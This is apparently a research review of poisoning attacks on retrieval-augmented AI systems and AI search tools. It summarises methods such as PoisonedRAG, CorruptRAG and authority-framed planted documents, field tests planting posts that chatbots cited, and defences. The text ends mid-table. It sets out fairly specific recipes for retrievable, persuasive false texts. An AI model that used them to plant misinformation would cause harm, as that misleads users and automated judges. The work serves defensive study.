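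An existing method for correcting bad retrieval didn't restore the models' accuracy. It scores documents for relevance and searches the wider web when the scores are low. Llama 2 got 50.6 percent of the claims right from memory, but 37.2 percent when it used this method with posts already linked to each claim. A misleading post can be highly relevant, and the extra web pages often added more noise.

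Searching seems most likely to hurt accuracy when the model already has a good chance of being right and the corpus is poor. Both conditions held in RAGuard, where many of the claims were old and famous and all the evidence came from Reddit. An outcome judge usually rules on something too recent or obscure for the model to have learned in training. Searching can therefore overturn fewer correct answers, but the judge is also less able to detect that a page is wrong.

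### Partisan sites that look like local news

Reddit posts at least look like opinions, but some partisan sites pose as local newspapers. ChatGPT drew on such sites during the 2026 US midterm campaign, according to Huo's report for the broadcaster NPR, *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026) reports that in NPR's test, ChatGPT cited at least one article from these sites in 19 responses about competitive House races, roughly half the total.

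When asked which candidates in a Michigan district cared about affordability, ChatGPT listed the Democrat Sean McCann first and linked to the *Kalamazoo Beacon*. The site described itself as covering Kalamazoo and southwest Michigan, but all 16 of its stories were about McCann, and NPR could not find out who ran it. Huo reported that Google's products avoided promoting the sites, so a search system can apparently keep them out.

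*Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026) reports on *Washington Post* tests of how often chatbots cited the Ballot Brief, an AI-written election guide that one man controls and designed to influence chatbots. ChatGPT cited it in 22 percent of its answers about the election, and Microsoft's Copilot in 75 percent. Claude at first relied on established guides from nonprofits, but frequently linked to the Ballot Brief in a second round of tests.

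A citation doesn't prove that a page changed the answer. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that AI answers mostly cited state-controlled and state-aligned media about as often as search engines linked to them, yet the chatbots failed less often than the search engines. But the criteria for failure differed. A chatbot could fail by repeating a false story or not challenging a false premise, while a search engine failed if the relevant links on its first page offered only false information.

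Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that the research group Forum AI tested four major chatbots and found that they failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources in 90 percent of their election answers. Nearly 36 percent of the answers contained a factual error. That figure is more useful for assessing whether a verdict is correct, because the 90 percent also includes answers that failed only on bias or sourcing.

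The model that does the searching also heavily affects which pages a judge reads. Miyazaki and Thompson (2026), in *Inside AI's election news diet*, collected more than 15,750 answers about Senate races from five models. Almost a fifth of GPT's citations were to candidates' own websites, which Claude almost never cited. Most pairs of models shared fewer than 10 percent of their sources when asked the same question on the same day. A panel of judges that use different models might benefit if each ran its own search, since one bad page would be less likely to reach them all.

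### Questions with few good pages

A data void is a topic on which a search finds few or no good pages. A single weak page can dominate the results because it has little competition. A candidate's record on affordability in one Michigan district may be a data void, but the winner of a presidential election is not. People can also fill a void on purpose. Lawfare describes state-backed propaganda outlets that imitate legitimate media to get false claims into AI models.

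An outcome judge will probably encounter data voids often. Most of what an AI agent does, such as booking a hall for a meeting or rescheduling a road crew, has small, local effects. No newspaper will report whether the hall was free or the crew turned up. The evidence may be in a booking system or a council's work log that the judge can't search. The pages it can find are often announcements from before the event, because people publicise plans and may not bother to report that they carried them out.

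Silence is weak evidence in such cases. Suppose a judge thinks it equally likely that a repair did or did not finish on time, and then finds no page that reports its completion. If $r$ is the chance that a timely finish would have produced a page the judge could find, and nobody posts false reports, then

$$P(\text{finished} \mid \text{no report}) = \frac{1-r}{2-r}.$$

For a large event with $r = 0.99$, the probability drops from 50 percent to about 1 percent. El Lahib and colleagues describe such a case, in which a detailed timeline of US-Iran conflict mentioned no war by 2024, suggesting that none had happened. For the repair of a small bridge, $r$ might be 0.1, and the probability drops only to 47 percent. A judge that treats the two omissions alike will wrongly mark many completed jobs as unfinished.

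Finding only an outdated page can be worse than finding nothing. Ouyang and colleagues found that models often gave a confident wrong answer when the search returned only an outdated answer, but tended to express uncertainty when it returned neither a current nor an outdated one. Ahdritz and Kleiman saw similar behaviour when the only relevant document came from an unreliable source. Turtel and colleagues' confidence filter would therefore remove many questions with no evidence, but it could keep one whose only evidence is the March story.

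## How does a planted document get retrieved and believed?

Unlike the March story, a planted document is written to fool a judge. It works only if the retriever ranks it among the top few results and the model that reads it then gives the answer its author wants.

Making a planted document easy to retrieve can conflict with making it convincing. A page that only repeated the question about the bridge would rank very high but give the judge no information. An engineer's report that never named the bridge might convince any judge that read it, but the search would probably miss it.

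### An attack on the retriever alone

An early attack was designed only to get passages ranked highly. Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, targeted retrievers that compare embeddings. They started from an ordinary passage and replaced its tokens step by step to bring its embedding closer to those of a group of questions. The resulting passages were mostly nonsense.

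Zhong and colleagues planted these passages in a corpus of 2.6 million texts and searched it with new questions. When they planted a single passage, one retriever, Contriever, returned it in the top 20 results for 84.2 percent of the questions. The other four embedding retrievers in the main test did so for 1 percent or fewer. With 500 planted passages, though, all five returned one or more for at least half of the questions.

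A passage built for one retriever almost never worked on another, and BM25, the word-matching formula, returned none of them. The attacker therefore needed access to the retriever's internals. The passages also rarely steered the answer, because they were nonsense. When other researchers later planted five such passages per question, the system gave the attacker's answer only 1 to 3 percent of the time.

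### One part for the search, one for the answer

Those researchers were Zou, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *PoisonedRAG*, which they first posted in 2024. RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, the general name for systems in which a model searches before it answers. The attacker picks questions $Q_1,\dots,Q_M$ and a false answer $R_i$ to each, then adds a set of texts $\Gamma$ to the corpus $D$ in order to solve

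$$\max_{\Gamma}\ \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}\big[\mathrm{LLM}(Q_i;\,E(Q_i;\,D\cup\Gamma)) = R_i\big].$$

Here $E$ returns the $k$ texts closest to the question, and the attacker wants to maximise the attack success rate. The attacker can't do this directly without seeing the corpus or the model. Zou and colleagues split each planted text into two parts, $P = S \oplus I$, where $\oplus$ means joining them end to end. Part $I$ is a short false statement, written by a language model, that leads a model to answer $R$ when the model reads nothing else. Part $S$ gets the text retrieved.

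Without access to the retriever, $S$ is the question itself, since no text is more similar to a question than its own wording. With access, the attacker can adjust $S$ further:

$$S = \arg\max_{S'}\ \mathrm{Sim}\big(f_Q(Q),\, f_T(S' \oplus I)\big),$$

where $f_Q$ and $f_T$ turn questions and texts into embeddings. Access made little difference. With Google's PaLM 2 as the model, success on one set of questions was 97 percent either way.

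The tests used 100 questions from each of three public datasets. Natural Questions has questions that people typed into Google, HotpotQA has questions that require combining several facts, and MS-MARCO has queries to Microsoft's Bing. Their corpora hold 2.7, 5.2 and 8.8 million texts, respectively. With five planted texts per question and no access to the retriever, the attack succeeded on 88 to 99 percent of questions across eight models, including GPT-4. Writing each text took about two queries to GPT-4.

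Zou and colleagues also planted each part alone. These are the results on NQ:

| Planted text | Share of retrieved texts that were planted | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Question wording only | 100% | 3% |
| False statement only | 48% | 69% |
| Both | 96% | 97% |

The question wording alone filled the context but had almost no effect. The false statement alone worked fairly well because there were five versions of it and some were often retrieved. On HotpotQA, adding the question wording was unnecessary, probably because a statement that answers such a detailed question already resembles the question.

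The 90 percent figure comes from a setting that greatly favours the attacker. The attacker planted five texts and the system read five, so the model seldom saw an honest one. An appendix to the technical report, *PoisonedRAG* (2024), fixes how many of the five texts are planted. The results are for the version of the attack in which the attacker has no access to the retriever.

| Planted texts out of five | NQ | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
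|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 54% | 44% |
| 2 | 76% | 64% | 65% |
| 3 | 84% | 78% | 84% |
| 4 | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 99% |

One false text among four others still worked about half the time. Some of those four would have been irrelevant to the question, so fewer than four would have supported a different answer.

Simple defences did not stop the PoisonedRAG attack. Rewording each question before the search lowered its success rate from 97 to 87 percent on NQ and from 91 to 79 percent on MS-MARCO. Removing exact duplicates had no effect, because no two planted texts were identical. Zou and colleagues also tried filtering by perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text's wording, but a filter strict enough to catch the planted texts discarded many clean ones. *SilentRetrieval* (2026) lists PoisonedRAG among the attacks that simple perplexity filters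 can catch, so this result may depend on the filter and the version of the attack. Retrieving 50 texts instead of five cut the planted share of the context to about 10 percent, but the attack still succeeded on 41 percent of HotpotQA questions.

### From five texts to one

Planting five texts for every question takes effort and may attract attention. In *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) limited the attacker to one text per question. Under that limit, PoisonedRAG's success rate on NQ fell to between 52 and 69 percent across four GPT models. The retriever still returned the planted text for 99 percent of questions, so the rate fell because the text persuaded the models less often.

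Their own attack, CorruptRAG, also uses the question's wording to get retrieved. The rest of the text describes the correct answer as outdated and the false one as current. This gives the model a reason to discount the honest texts retrieved alongside it, and it exploits the preference for newer information that Chiang and Lee measured. A second version rewrites the same content as ordinary prose. The two versions succeeded on 84 to 98 percent of questions across the three datasets and four GPT models. Neither version contains explicit instructions to the model, and a detector that caught 95 percent of prompt injections on NQ caught only 10 percent of these texts.

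In *One Shot Dominance* (2025), by Chang, Li and colleagues, the planted document covers every person, thing and relationship in the question, so that it reads as a self-contained chain of evidence. To seem authoritative, it also includes an endorsement from a suitable institution and a recent date. The attack's average success rate across six models was 87.0 percent on HotpotQA, 81.5 percent on MS-MARCO and 77.8 percent on NQ.

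Chang and colleagues also tested the chain of evidence and the endorsement separately. On NQ, the retriever returned the chain-of-evidence text for 93 percent of questions and the endorsed text for only 65 percent. GPT-4o gave the false answer to 64 percent of all questions with the chain of evidence and 48 percent with the endorsement. As a share of the questions for which the text was retrieved, that is about 69 percent for the chain of evidence and 74 percent for the endorsement, and the gap was wider for the other five models. The endorsement seems to have made a text harder to retrieve but more convincing once retrieved, although the questions for which the retriever found it may also have been easier to attack.

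Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ToxicRAG*, put the false answer in a story that states the accepted answer, describes invented events that overturned it, and names several authorities that supposedly agree on the new one. The attack succeeded on 61 to 91 percent of questions, depending on the dataset and which of four small open models answered. Lu and colleagues also retested the earlier attacks with one text each, and the table gives the range across models on NQ.

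| Attack | Success in its own study | Success in Lu and colleagues' tests |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 88–97% (five texts) | 30–46% |
| CorruptRAG, direct version | 89–97% | 47–58% |
| CorruptRAG, rewritten version | 85–95% | 73–77% |
| *One Shot Dominance* | 74–81% | 80–83% |
| ToxicRAG | 86–91% | – |

The direct version of CorruptRAG had a success rate about 40 percentage points lower in Lu and colleagues' study than in Zhang and colleagues'. The studies used different models, corpora and scoring methods. Zhang and colleagues followed Zou and colleagues' procedure, which counts an attack as successful if the false answer appears anywhere in the response. Lu and colleagues had a language model judge whether the response adopted the false answer, and excluded questions on which the system had given that answer before the attack. Success rates from different papers are therefore a poor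 basis for ranking attacks. Even the comparison within Lu and colleagues' study is only rough, because each figure comes from one run and the attacks may have been tested on different questions.

The scoring method matters most when honest texts remain in the context. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) planted one PoisonedRAG passage for each of 100 HotpotQA questions. The false answer appeared in 60 of the responses, but a second model judged that only 35 endorsed it, with 9 uncertain. Zou and colleagues, using five planted texts, found that text matching and human judgement differed by at most 8 points. A model that reads both honest and planted texts is probably more likely to mention the false answer while doubting or rejecting it.

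### How much of a success rate is the attack's effect?

Let $e$ be exposure, $f$ the following rate, and $b$ the share of questions on which the system would have given the attacker's answer anyway. The attack success rate (ASR) is then

$$\mathrm{ASR} = b + (1-b)\,e f.$$

Only the second term is the effect of the attack. The formula assumes that exposure is equally likely whichever way the verdict would have gone, and that a planted document never pushes a verdict away from the side it supports.

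Suppose the bridge judge would wrongly rule "finished" in 20 of 100 runs without any attack, because the March story misleads it. With the same exposure rate (40 percent) and following rate (25 percent) as before, the planted report flips 8 of the other 80 verdicts, which brings the success rate to 28 percent. If an experimenter pasted the report into every context, it would flip 20 verdicts, and the success rate would be 40 percent. Treating that 40 percent as the report's effect in real use would overstate the effect fivefold, since the report flips only 8 of 100 verdicts there.

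Lu and colleagues' MS-MARCO results show the same gap in real data. The retriever returned a planted document for 66 percent of questions, and the attack succeeded on 61 to 63 percent. The models therefore gave the false answer in roughly 92 to 95 percent of the cases where they read a planted document. A test that forced the document into the context would probably have shown a success rate above 90 percent. The 66 percent includes cases where the retriever returned only a document written for a different question, so it may have returned the right one less often. *Logic Hijacking of RAG* (2026) reports overall success, retrieval and success given retrieval separately, so readers can see where an attack fails.

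The baseline $b$ is usually small in these studies, but it isn't zero. In one of Chang and colleagues' tests, Llama 3 70B gave the false answer to 69 of 100 questions, but the retriever had returned the planted document for only 68, so at least one false answer was not caused by the attack. Dahal and Xiong found that, with no planted passage, a cautionary prompt reduced the number of HotpotQA responses containing the false answer by 13 out of 100. At least 13 responses must have contained it without the prompt, so the planted passage can account for a net increase of at most 47 of the 60 matches.

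For a judge, $b$ is likely to be larger, because a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, whereas a random wrong answer to "who wrote this song?" seldom comes up by chance. Kota's best judges were wrong on about 17 percent of questions, and an attacker who wanted one of those wrong verdicts would have got it without planting a document.

Multiplying exposure from one experiment by a following rate from another can also underestimate how often the attack flips verdicts. Both $e$ and $f$ tend to be higher on obscure questions, where the planted page competes with few honest pages. Suppose $b$ is zero and half of all questions are obscure, with $e = 0.8$ and $f = 0.6$, while both rates are 0.2 for the other half. Multiplying the averages, 0.5 and 0.4, gives an estimate of 20 percent of verdicts flipped, but the attack actually flips 26 percent. An attacker who targets only the obscure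 questions flips 48 percent.

### Is exposure as high in working systems?

Exposure in these experiments was often close to 100 percent, partly because the test systems were simple. Lu and colleagues did not search the full corpora. Their NQ index held 115 to 127 clean passages and 100 planted documents, so nearly half of it was planted. The MS-MARCO index, with 9,139 clean passages, was the only one where the retriever often failed to return a planted document. Zou and colleagues provide stronger evidence because they used a Wikipedia corpus of 21 million texts and their attack still succeeded on 94 to 100 percent of questions, though they also planted five texts per question.

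Many working systems also split documents into chunks before indexing them. A second model, called a reranker, then reads each of the best chunks with the question and reorders them. Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, measured how much of a planted document's similarity to the question remains in its best chunk. At the smallest chunk size, the median for three existing attacks, including PoisonedRAG, was only about 30 to 34 percent. Rerankers reliably kept a chunk only when it retained at least 70 percent. Splitting matters less for very short texts, which may fit in one chunk. *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* (2026) reports that existing attacks became largely ineffective once an operator trained the reranker on clean documents from its own field.

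Combining word matching with embeddings can also help against planted documents. In *Semantic Chameleon*, Thornton (2026) tested an attack that needs the retriever to return two planted documents together, using a corpus of 67,941 posts from a computer security forum. The attack worked in 19 of 50 attempts against embeddings alone and in none against the combination. But this attack, like Zhong and colleagues', tunes its text to an embedding model. A PoisonedRAG text that contains the question's own words should also score well on word matching.

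In all three studies, the researchers then designed an attack for the stronger system and regained some or all of the lost effectiveness. Thornton's adapted attack succeeded 20 to 44 percent of the time, and Nie and colleagues' kept a median of 81 percent of its similarity at the smallest chunk size. An attacker who knows roughly how a judge searches can therefore expect a planted document to get much more exposure than one who doesn't.

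### Who can plant a document, and what must they know?

All of these experiments begin with the planted text already in the index. Real exposure also depends on getting it there:

$$e = a\,r,$$

where $a$ is the chance that the document is in the index when the judge searches, and $r$ is the chance that the retriever then returns it. The studies set $a$ to 1. If editors removed half of all planted Wikipedia edits before the index copied them, exposure would halve.

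Zou and colleagues list several ways to plant a document, including editing Wikipedia, publishing fake news and having an insider add texts to a company's database. They cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could edit 6.5 percent of Wikipedia documents. If a private corpus has strict controls, only an insider may be able to plant a document. On the open web anyone can publish a page, but a search engine still has to index it and rank it highly.

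The attacks also assume that the attacker knows the question. A prediction market meets this condition because it publishes its questions in advance, and Kota's search template repeats them word for word. Small changes in wording offer little protection. When Chang and colleagues paraphrased the questions, attack success fell by at most 6 points and sometimes rose.

Judges that plan their own searches are harder to target. Zou and colleagues tested PoisonedRAG on an agent that writes its own queries and reads the results before searching again. The attack succeeded 72 percent of the time on NQ, 58 percent on HotpotQA and 52 percent on MS-MARCO, compared with 97, 99 and 91 percent against the ordinary system. Additional context can also make attacks less successful. When Chang and colleagues put three rounds of related conversation before the question, success against GPT-3.5 fell from 90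 to 61 percent on HotpotQA. They suggest that the conversation may have supplied evidence for the right answer.

An attacker who doesn't know the exact question can target a group of questions. *UniC-RAG* (2025) describes an attack that sorts many questions into groups and writes each planted text so that the retriever returns it for a whole group. A text aimed at one question, however, is rarely retrieved for others, so an operator who spot-checked a judge on different questions would probably not notice it. When Zou and colleagues planted such texts and then asked 1,000 unrelated questions, the retriever returned a planted text for only 0.3 percent of them.

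### How much do honest documents help?

When Zhang and colleagues checked 50 NQ questions without an attack, most had fewer than three relevant texts among the top five results. A planted document therefore often competes with at most two relevant texts, even on questions about well-known facts.

Chang and colleagues varied the competition directly. They took 118 questions that GPT-3.5 could answer from memory and mixed false documents with honest ones. The false documents were either plain, with only the answer changed, or carried signs of authority. GPT-4o gave the false answer this often:

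| Honest share of documents | Plain false document | False document with signs of authority |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 17.9% | 55.5% |
| 67% | 7.6% | 43.5% |
| 75% | 2.5% | 46.1% |

Honest documents almost stopped the models from following the plain falsehood, but were much less effective against the one with apparent official backing. The models could also rely on their own memory to counter the falsehoods. An outcome judge usually has no relevant memory, so it could well follow planted documents more often.

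Honest publishers can use some of the same methods. When three-quarters of the documents were false, rewriting the true ones as self-contained chains of evidence raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 60.7 to 75.7 percent. Similarly, a council notice that names the bridge, the work and the date in one paragraph should do better than one filed under a road number.

Adding honest texts protects least against a planted document that explains them away. Zhang and colleagues tested a defence that adds correct information to the context. On NQ, it cut the success rate of PoisonedRAG with one planted text from 69 to 14 percent, but that of the direct version of CorruptRAG only from 97 to 80 percent. In the bridge case, a planted report could acknowledge that the council had expected delays and then claim that the crew caught up. The judge would need evidence from outside the report to check that claim.

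## Can planted pages reach a judge through a public search engine?

To get a judge to retrieve a planted page from the open web, an attacker has to outrank other people's pages in an index that outsiders can't inspect. Field tests from 2026 suggest that this is often easy for an obscure topic, as long as the page is on a site the search tool already favours. It is much harder for a topic with plenty of existing coverage. Most of these tests counted citations or mentions, though, and a judge can cite a page without deciding in favour of the answer it supports.

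### How a page climbs the results

A web search engine ranks a page by how well its text matches the query and by the page's standing, for instance how many other sites link to it. In search engine optimization, an author uses words that people are likely to search for and tries to get links from other sites. Publishing on a site that already ranks well is quicker, because a new page there benefits from the site's existing reputation. Reddit, Wikipedia and many blogging platforms let almost anyone publish on them.

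Generative engine optimization means writing or placing web content so that AI search tools cite or repeat it. *GEOHunter* (2026) maps a network of such content on Chinese platforms. It divides the work into writing content in forms the tools favour, such as ranked lists of recommendations, and placing it, repeatedly and in a coordinated way, on the platforms each tool reads.

The evidence is mixed on whether rewriting a page makes it more visible in AI answers. *SlopShape* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Aggarwal and colleagues in which edits raised a page's visibility by up to 40 percent, though stuffing the page with keywords did little. But according to *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026), the page in that experiment was already among the sources given to the model. The paper also cites a recent benchmark in which most such methods were useless or harmful, while ordinary search engine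 optimization still worked. An attacker must first get the page retrieved, and a rewrite that makes it more prominent after retrieval may not help with that.

One tool may also retrieve a page that another does not find. A companion study to *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) found that four live AI search engines cited very few of the same sources when given the same prompt. Miyazaki and Thompson found a similar pattern for election questions.

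### Which sites do AI search tools cite?

In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) put 120 questions to each of ten AI search tools in March 2026 and collected 17,211 citations to 6,356 sites. Each tool's 20 most-cited sites accounted for 20.5 percent of citations at DeepSeek and 70.8 percent at Wenxin, which belongs to the Chinese search company Baidu. Between six and ten of each tool's ten most-cited sites let ordinary users publish.

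The researchers then tried to open accounts and post on 22 publishing platforms linked to frequently cited sites. Fifteen had low or medium barriers to both, and 18 published posts within minutes or with no visible delay. Reddit was one of the harder platforms because its communities may require new users to earn points from other users before posting, and their moderators delete many posts.

Some tools rely heavily on sites run by their parent companies. Wenxin gave 24.4 percent of its citations to sites run by its parent, Baidu, which is 13.7 times the share those sites received from the other tools. An operator's choice of search tool therefore also determines whose moderators the judge relies on.

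### Planting a concept that did not exist

In April, Liu and colleagues published 27 posts on nine platforms that the tools often cited. Each platform got one post about an invented concept, one giving an opinion on a familiar subject and one about an invented product. The posts contained distinctive phrases or numbers so the researchers could recognise their material in an answer. They then questioned all ten tools every day for a week. The last two columns below count only answers from the day a tool first cited a planted post.

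| Topic | Tools that cited a planted post | Answers citing a planted post | Answers repeating a planted detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 63% | 32% |
| Opinion on a familiar subject | 3 of 10 | 19% | 4% |
| Invented product | 3 of 10 | 36% | 5% |

The eight tools that cited the concept included all four from the English-language web: ChatGPT, Google's AI search, Grok and Perplexity. When Grok cited a planted post, it repeated a planted detail 53 percent of the time, whereas Perplexity cited the posts but never repeated their planted details. Across the week and all three topics, 17.5 percent of answers cited a planted post and 7.5 percent repeated a planted detail.

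Planting worked on more topics in a follow-up test than the opinion and product results might suggest. The researchers invented ten more topics, including foods, places and products, and published three posts about each. For nine of the ten topics, at least one answer cited a planted post or repeated a planted detail, and five of the ten tools cited posts about the median topic. Across all 2,100 answers, 32.4 percent cited a planted post and 28.8 percent repeated a planted detail.

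A citation shows that the tool retrieved the page, so the planted pages were retrieved at least as often as they were cited. Repeating a detail is weaker evidence of how often tools follow planted pages, because the invented topics were deliberately data voids, and a tool asked about one had no other source to compare with the planted post. The opinion posts competed with existing coverage and did worse, but the topics also differed in other ways, and Liu and colleagues do not claim to have isolated the cause. A question about repairs to a small bridge probably falls between these two cases, because few pages would compete with a planted one, but the council's notice would be among them.

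Where the researchers posted mattered more than how often. They wrote five pairs of matching articles about little-known places and posted one article from each pair on a platform that AI tools often cited and the other on one that the tools rarely or never cited. In every pair, the tools cited or repeated a detail from the article on the often-cited platform first. It took 20 posts on the best of the other platforms before any tool picked one up, and 40 posts on a self-hosted WordPress site got no citation within a week.

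Posting more articles on a favoured platform increased citations. One article on the Chinese platform Sohu received 24 citations across the ten tools, while 20 articles received 128. The single article and the set of 20 covered different invented topics, so some of the difference may come from the topics.

Timing could limit an attack on a judge that rules soon after an event, because the tools that cited the invented concept took from one day to more than five days to do so. A judge could also rely on a planted page after its author or a moderator had taken it down. The researchers deleted all their posts after 11 days, but ByteDance's search tool, Doubao, was still citing them on days 12 to 15.

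Liu and colleagues also bought the service from a commercial vendor. For $14, the vendor published 13 posts about a fictitious research method on five platforms within 28 minutes of payment. An hour later, Doubao cited one of the posts and repeated its invented details, which no tool had given in its answers before the purchase. This was one purchase and one tool, so it doesn't show how often such purchases work. The vendor used accounts with a history of posts on unrelated subjects, which would make them harder to spot than new accounts.

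### A short comment on a popular page

An attacker may be able to add text to an existing page instead of creating a new one. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) studied short additions to pages that anyone can edit or comment on. They tested deep-research agents, which run many searches on a question and write a report with citations. An attacker can't predict the searches because the agent writes them itself, but the researchers found that differently worded questions on one topic often led to the same few pages.

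Across 176 questions on 11 topics, three open-source agents retrieved 17 to 23 percent of their pages from sites such as Reddit and YouTube. One agent, OmniThink, retrieved the same YouTube video for 11 questions in a set of product comparisons.

The researchers used software to alter each agent's search results instead of posting anything online. When the results included the user-written page that the agent retrieved most often on that topic, the software added about 13 words promoting something fictional to the page's extract.

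| | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 60.6% | 76.2% | 57.4% |
| Exposed reports that mentioned the fictional name | 50.6% | 48.6% | 37.8% |
| All reports that mentioned it | 30.7% | 37.1% | 21.7% |

No report mentioned the fictional name without exposure, so the last row is the product of the other two. The paper's headline figure of 38 to 51 percent comes from the middle row and excludes runs in which the page never appeared. The relevant range for a user of the agent is 22 to 37 percent.

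Even that range may not hold on live sites, where a search engine selects which lines of a page to show and a moderator may delete the comment before the engine indexes it. All three agents also used GPT-4o-mini, a small and fairly old model. In a harder test, the researchers added about 130 words to the end of full Reddit threads, so the planted text made up no more than 4 percent of the text retrieved. The fictional name still appeared in 18 to 31 percent of reports, though this attack targeted three pages per topic instead of one.

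Getting an invented product or business mentioned in a report is also a smaller success than flipping a verdict, because a report can list it alongside real ones, while a judge has to choose between "finished" and "not finished". Co-STORM, for example, recommended an invented Mexican restaurant in Austin along with several real ones. The agents were harder to persuade on some topics than others. An invented roadside-assistance service appeared in 45 to 100 percent of exposed reports, depending on the agent, and an invented cryptocurrency in 0 to 30 percent.

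Exposure also depended on the topic. The agents never retrieved the target page for questions about weight-loss supplements, perhaps because health authorities already cover that subject. In a separate set of 460 questions about supplements with thin medical evidence, 21.5 percent of runs were exposed and 10 percent of reports named a compound that doesn't exist.

### What has already worked on live tools

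BBC technology reporter Thomas Germain used a made-up blog post to get AI tools to call him a champion hot-dog eater. Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* describes the experiment as simple. Marketplace's *How easy is it to game AI search results?* (2026) mentions a researcher who invented a deodorant brand and got ChatGPT to recommend it over real products.

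Germain's success with a blog seems to conflict with the result for the WordPress site, which no tool cited even after 40 posts. Competition may explain part of the difference. Nobody else had ranked technology reporters by their hot-dog eating, whereas the WordPress posts were about real places and competed with an article on a better-placed site. Germain is also a known journalist, so his blog may already have had some standing with search engines.

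Chatbots can repeat planted text as fact even when it contains obvious warnings. Almira Osmanovic Thunström and colleagues posted preprints (papers no journal has reviewed yet) about a disease they had invented. Smithsonian Magazine reports that chatbots then described the disease as real, although the papers credited funding from the "Galactic Triad" and at least one stated that it was entirely made up. Some scientists also cited the papers, so careless reading by people is part of the problem. It isn't clear how much the chatbots learned about the disease from searching and how much from training.

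Scammers have a more direct interest in AI answers. *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes a test in which the company Podqi asked three chatbots where to buy products from about 151 brands. Risky sites, such as imitations of real shops, appeared in 15 percent of Perplexity's answers, 8 percent of ChatGPT's and 4 percent of Gemini's. Of the answers that showed a risky site, 57 percent recommended it, 34 percent listed it without comment and 9 percent warned against it.

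The risky sites turned up most often for smaller brands and for questions about a brand's regional website. Those questions are probably data voids too. The test shows that dishonest pages regularly get through the filters of commercial tools, but it doesn't show that anyone designed the sites to attract chatbots. Many may have been built to catch people using ordinary search.

### What are companies doing about it?

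Some known hoaxes no longer work. When Gizmodo asked again about hot-dog-eating reporters, Google's AI answered that no prominent technology journalists were known for it, and ChatGPT no longer called Germain a champion. After some prodding, Google's tool described the episode as a case of misinformation. The companies may have corrected the answer, or news coverage of the hoax may have given the tools better sources, but neither would protect against a new hoax.

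The choice of sources can make a larger difference. When Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov at Cornell ran 176 questions, OpenAI's deep-research tool cited user-written pages in 3 of its 748 citations, while Google's Gemini Deep Research cited them in 623 of 5,157. The researchers couldn't see what either tool had retrieved, so OpenAI's may have read such pages without citing them. They also couldn't test the attack on these products without posting false text on the live web, which they considered unethical.

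Site owners and governments also have some control. After a draft of the Cornell study came out, moderators of a Reddit community about medical supplements recognised that people were already trying this on them, and changed their rules. Reddit responded that it has long fought spam, bots and coordinated campaigns, and that it may ask the owners of suspicious automated accounts to prove that a person is behind them (Antipov, 2026, *Как обмануть ChatGPT короткой фразой c Reddit?*). *GEOHunter* notes that regulators in China treat undisclosed promotion of this kind as a consumer-protection problem. Such regulation helps against a company selling deodorant, but probably less against someone who wants to change one verdict and then disappear.

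### The dispute over the Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of websites that republish pro-Russian claims in many languages and in enormous volume. Researchers disagree about whether it has succeeded in "grooming" AI models, which means flooding the web with text so that models are trained on it or find it in searches.

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from the network in about a third of their answers. It tested the chatbots on 15 claims that the network had spread, presenting each as a neutral question, a leading question and a request from someone who wanted to spread the claim.

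Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion in the *HKS Misinformation Review*. In their tests of four chatbots, 5 percent of answers repeated disinformation and 8 percent referred to a site in the network. The references tended to appear in answers about topics that reliable outlets had barely covered, so the researchers blamed data voids more than deliberate manipulation.

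Differences in the questions probably explain much of the gap between a third and 5 percent. A leading question already assumes the false claim, so a chatbot that repeats the claim may be agreeing with the user rather than relying on a website. NewsGuard's figure is better read as a measure of how badly chatbots do when users push them, and the 5 percent figure as closer to ordinary use. NPR's 2026 test of chatbots on foreign propaganda also points toward the lower figure.

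Both explanations can also be true of the same page. A propagandist who publishes on every conceivable subject will fill some voids, intentionally or not. The experiments by Liu and colleagues give some support to each explanation, because planted posts did best on topics with no other coverage and did better in larger numbers. The explanations differ in the remedy they suggest. If voids are the main cause, honest pages on neglected subjects should push the network's pages out of the results, but they might not be enough if the main cause is flooding.

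Other groups have tried the same approach. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* describes a fake US think tank whose website published more than half a million words in nine days. *The Guardian* called this an effort to prime chatbots to make pro-Israel arguments. Nick Cleveland-Stout of the Quincy Institute, a US think tank, found that the Israeli government had paid the advertising firm behind the site nearly a million dollars through subcontracts. The volume and cost show intent, but they don't show whether any chatbot changed its answers.

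### What happens when a false page comes first?

Field tests on the live web can't control what else a search returns. To control this, Shah and Ozgur (2026) built small artificial internets in *Synthetic Web*. GPT-5 wrote four invented worlds with 15,476 articles on 77 websites, and 43 percent of the sites were unreliable by design. The researchers tested 587 questions with short, exact answers, such as the maximum fine under a fictional law. They had removed any question that GPT-5 could answer without searching in at least two of four attempts.

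Each model could search and open articles for up to 100 rounds. Each search combined word matching with embeddings and returned ten results, each with a title, an extract and the site's name. In the adversarial version, the first search also returned a false article written for that question, always ranked first. Nothing else changed, so the drop in accuracy measures the effect of that article. Every model attempted each question ten times in both versions, and Claude Opus 4.1 checked the answers against the correct ones.

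| Model | Correct without the planted article | Correct with it | Net share of correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
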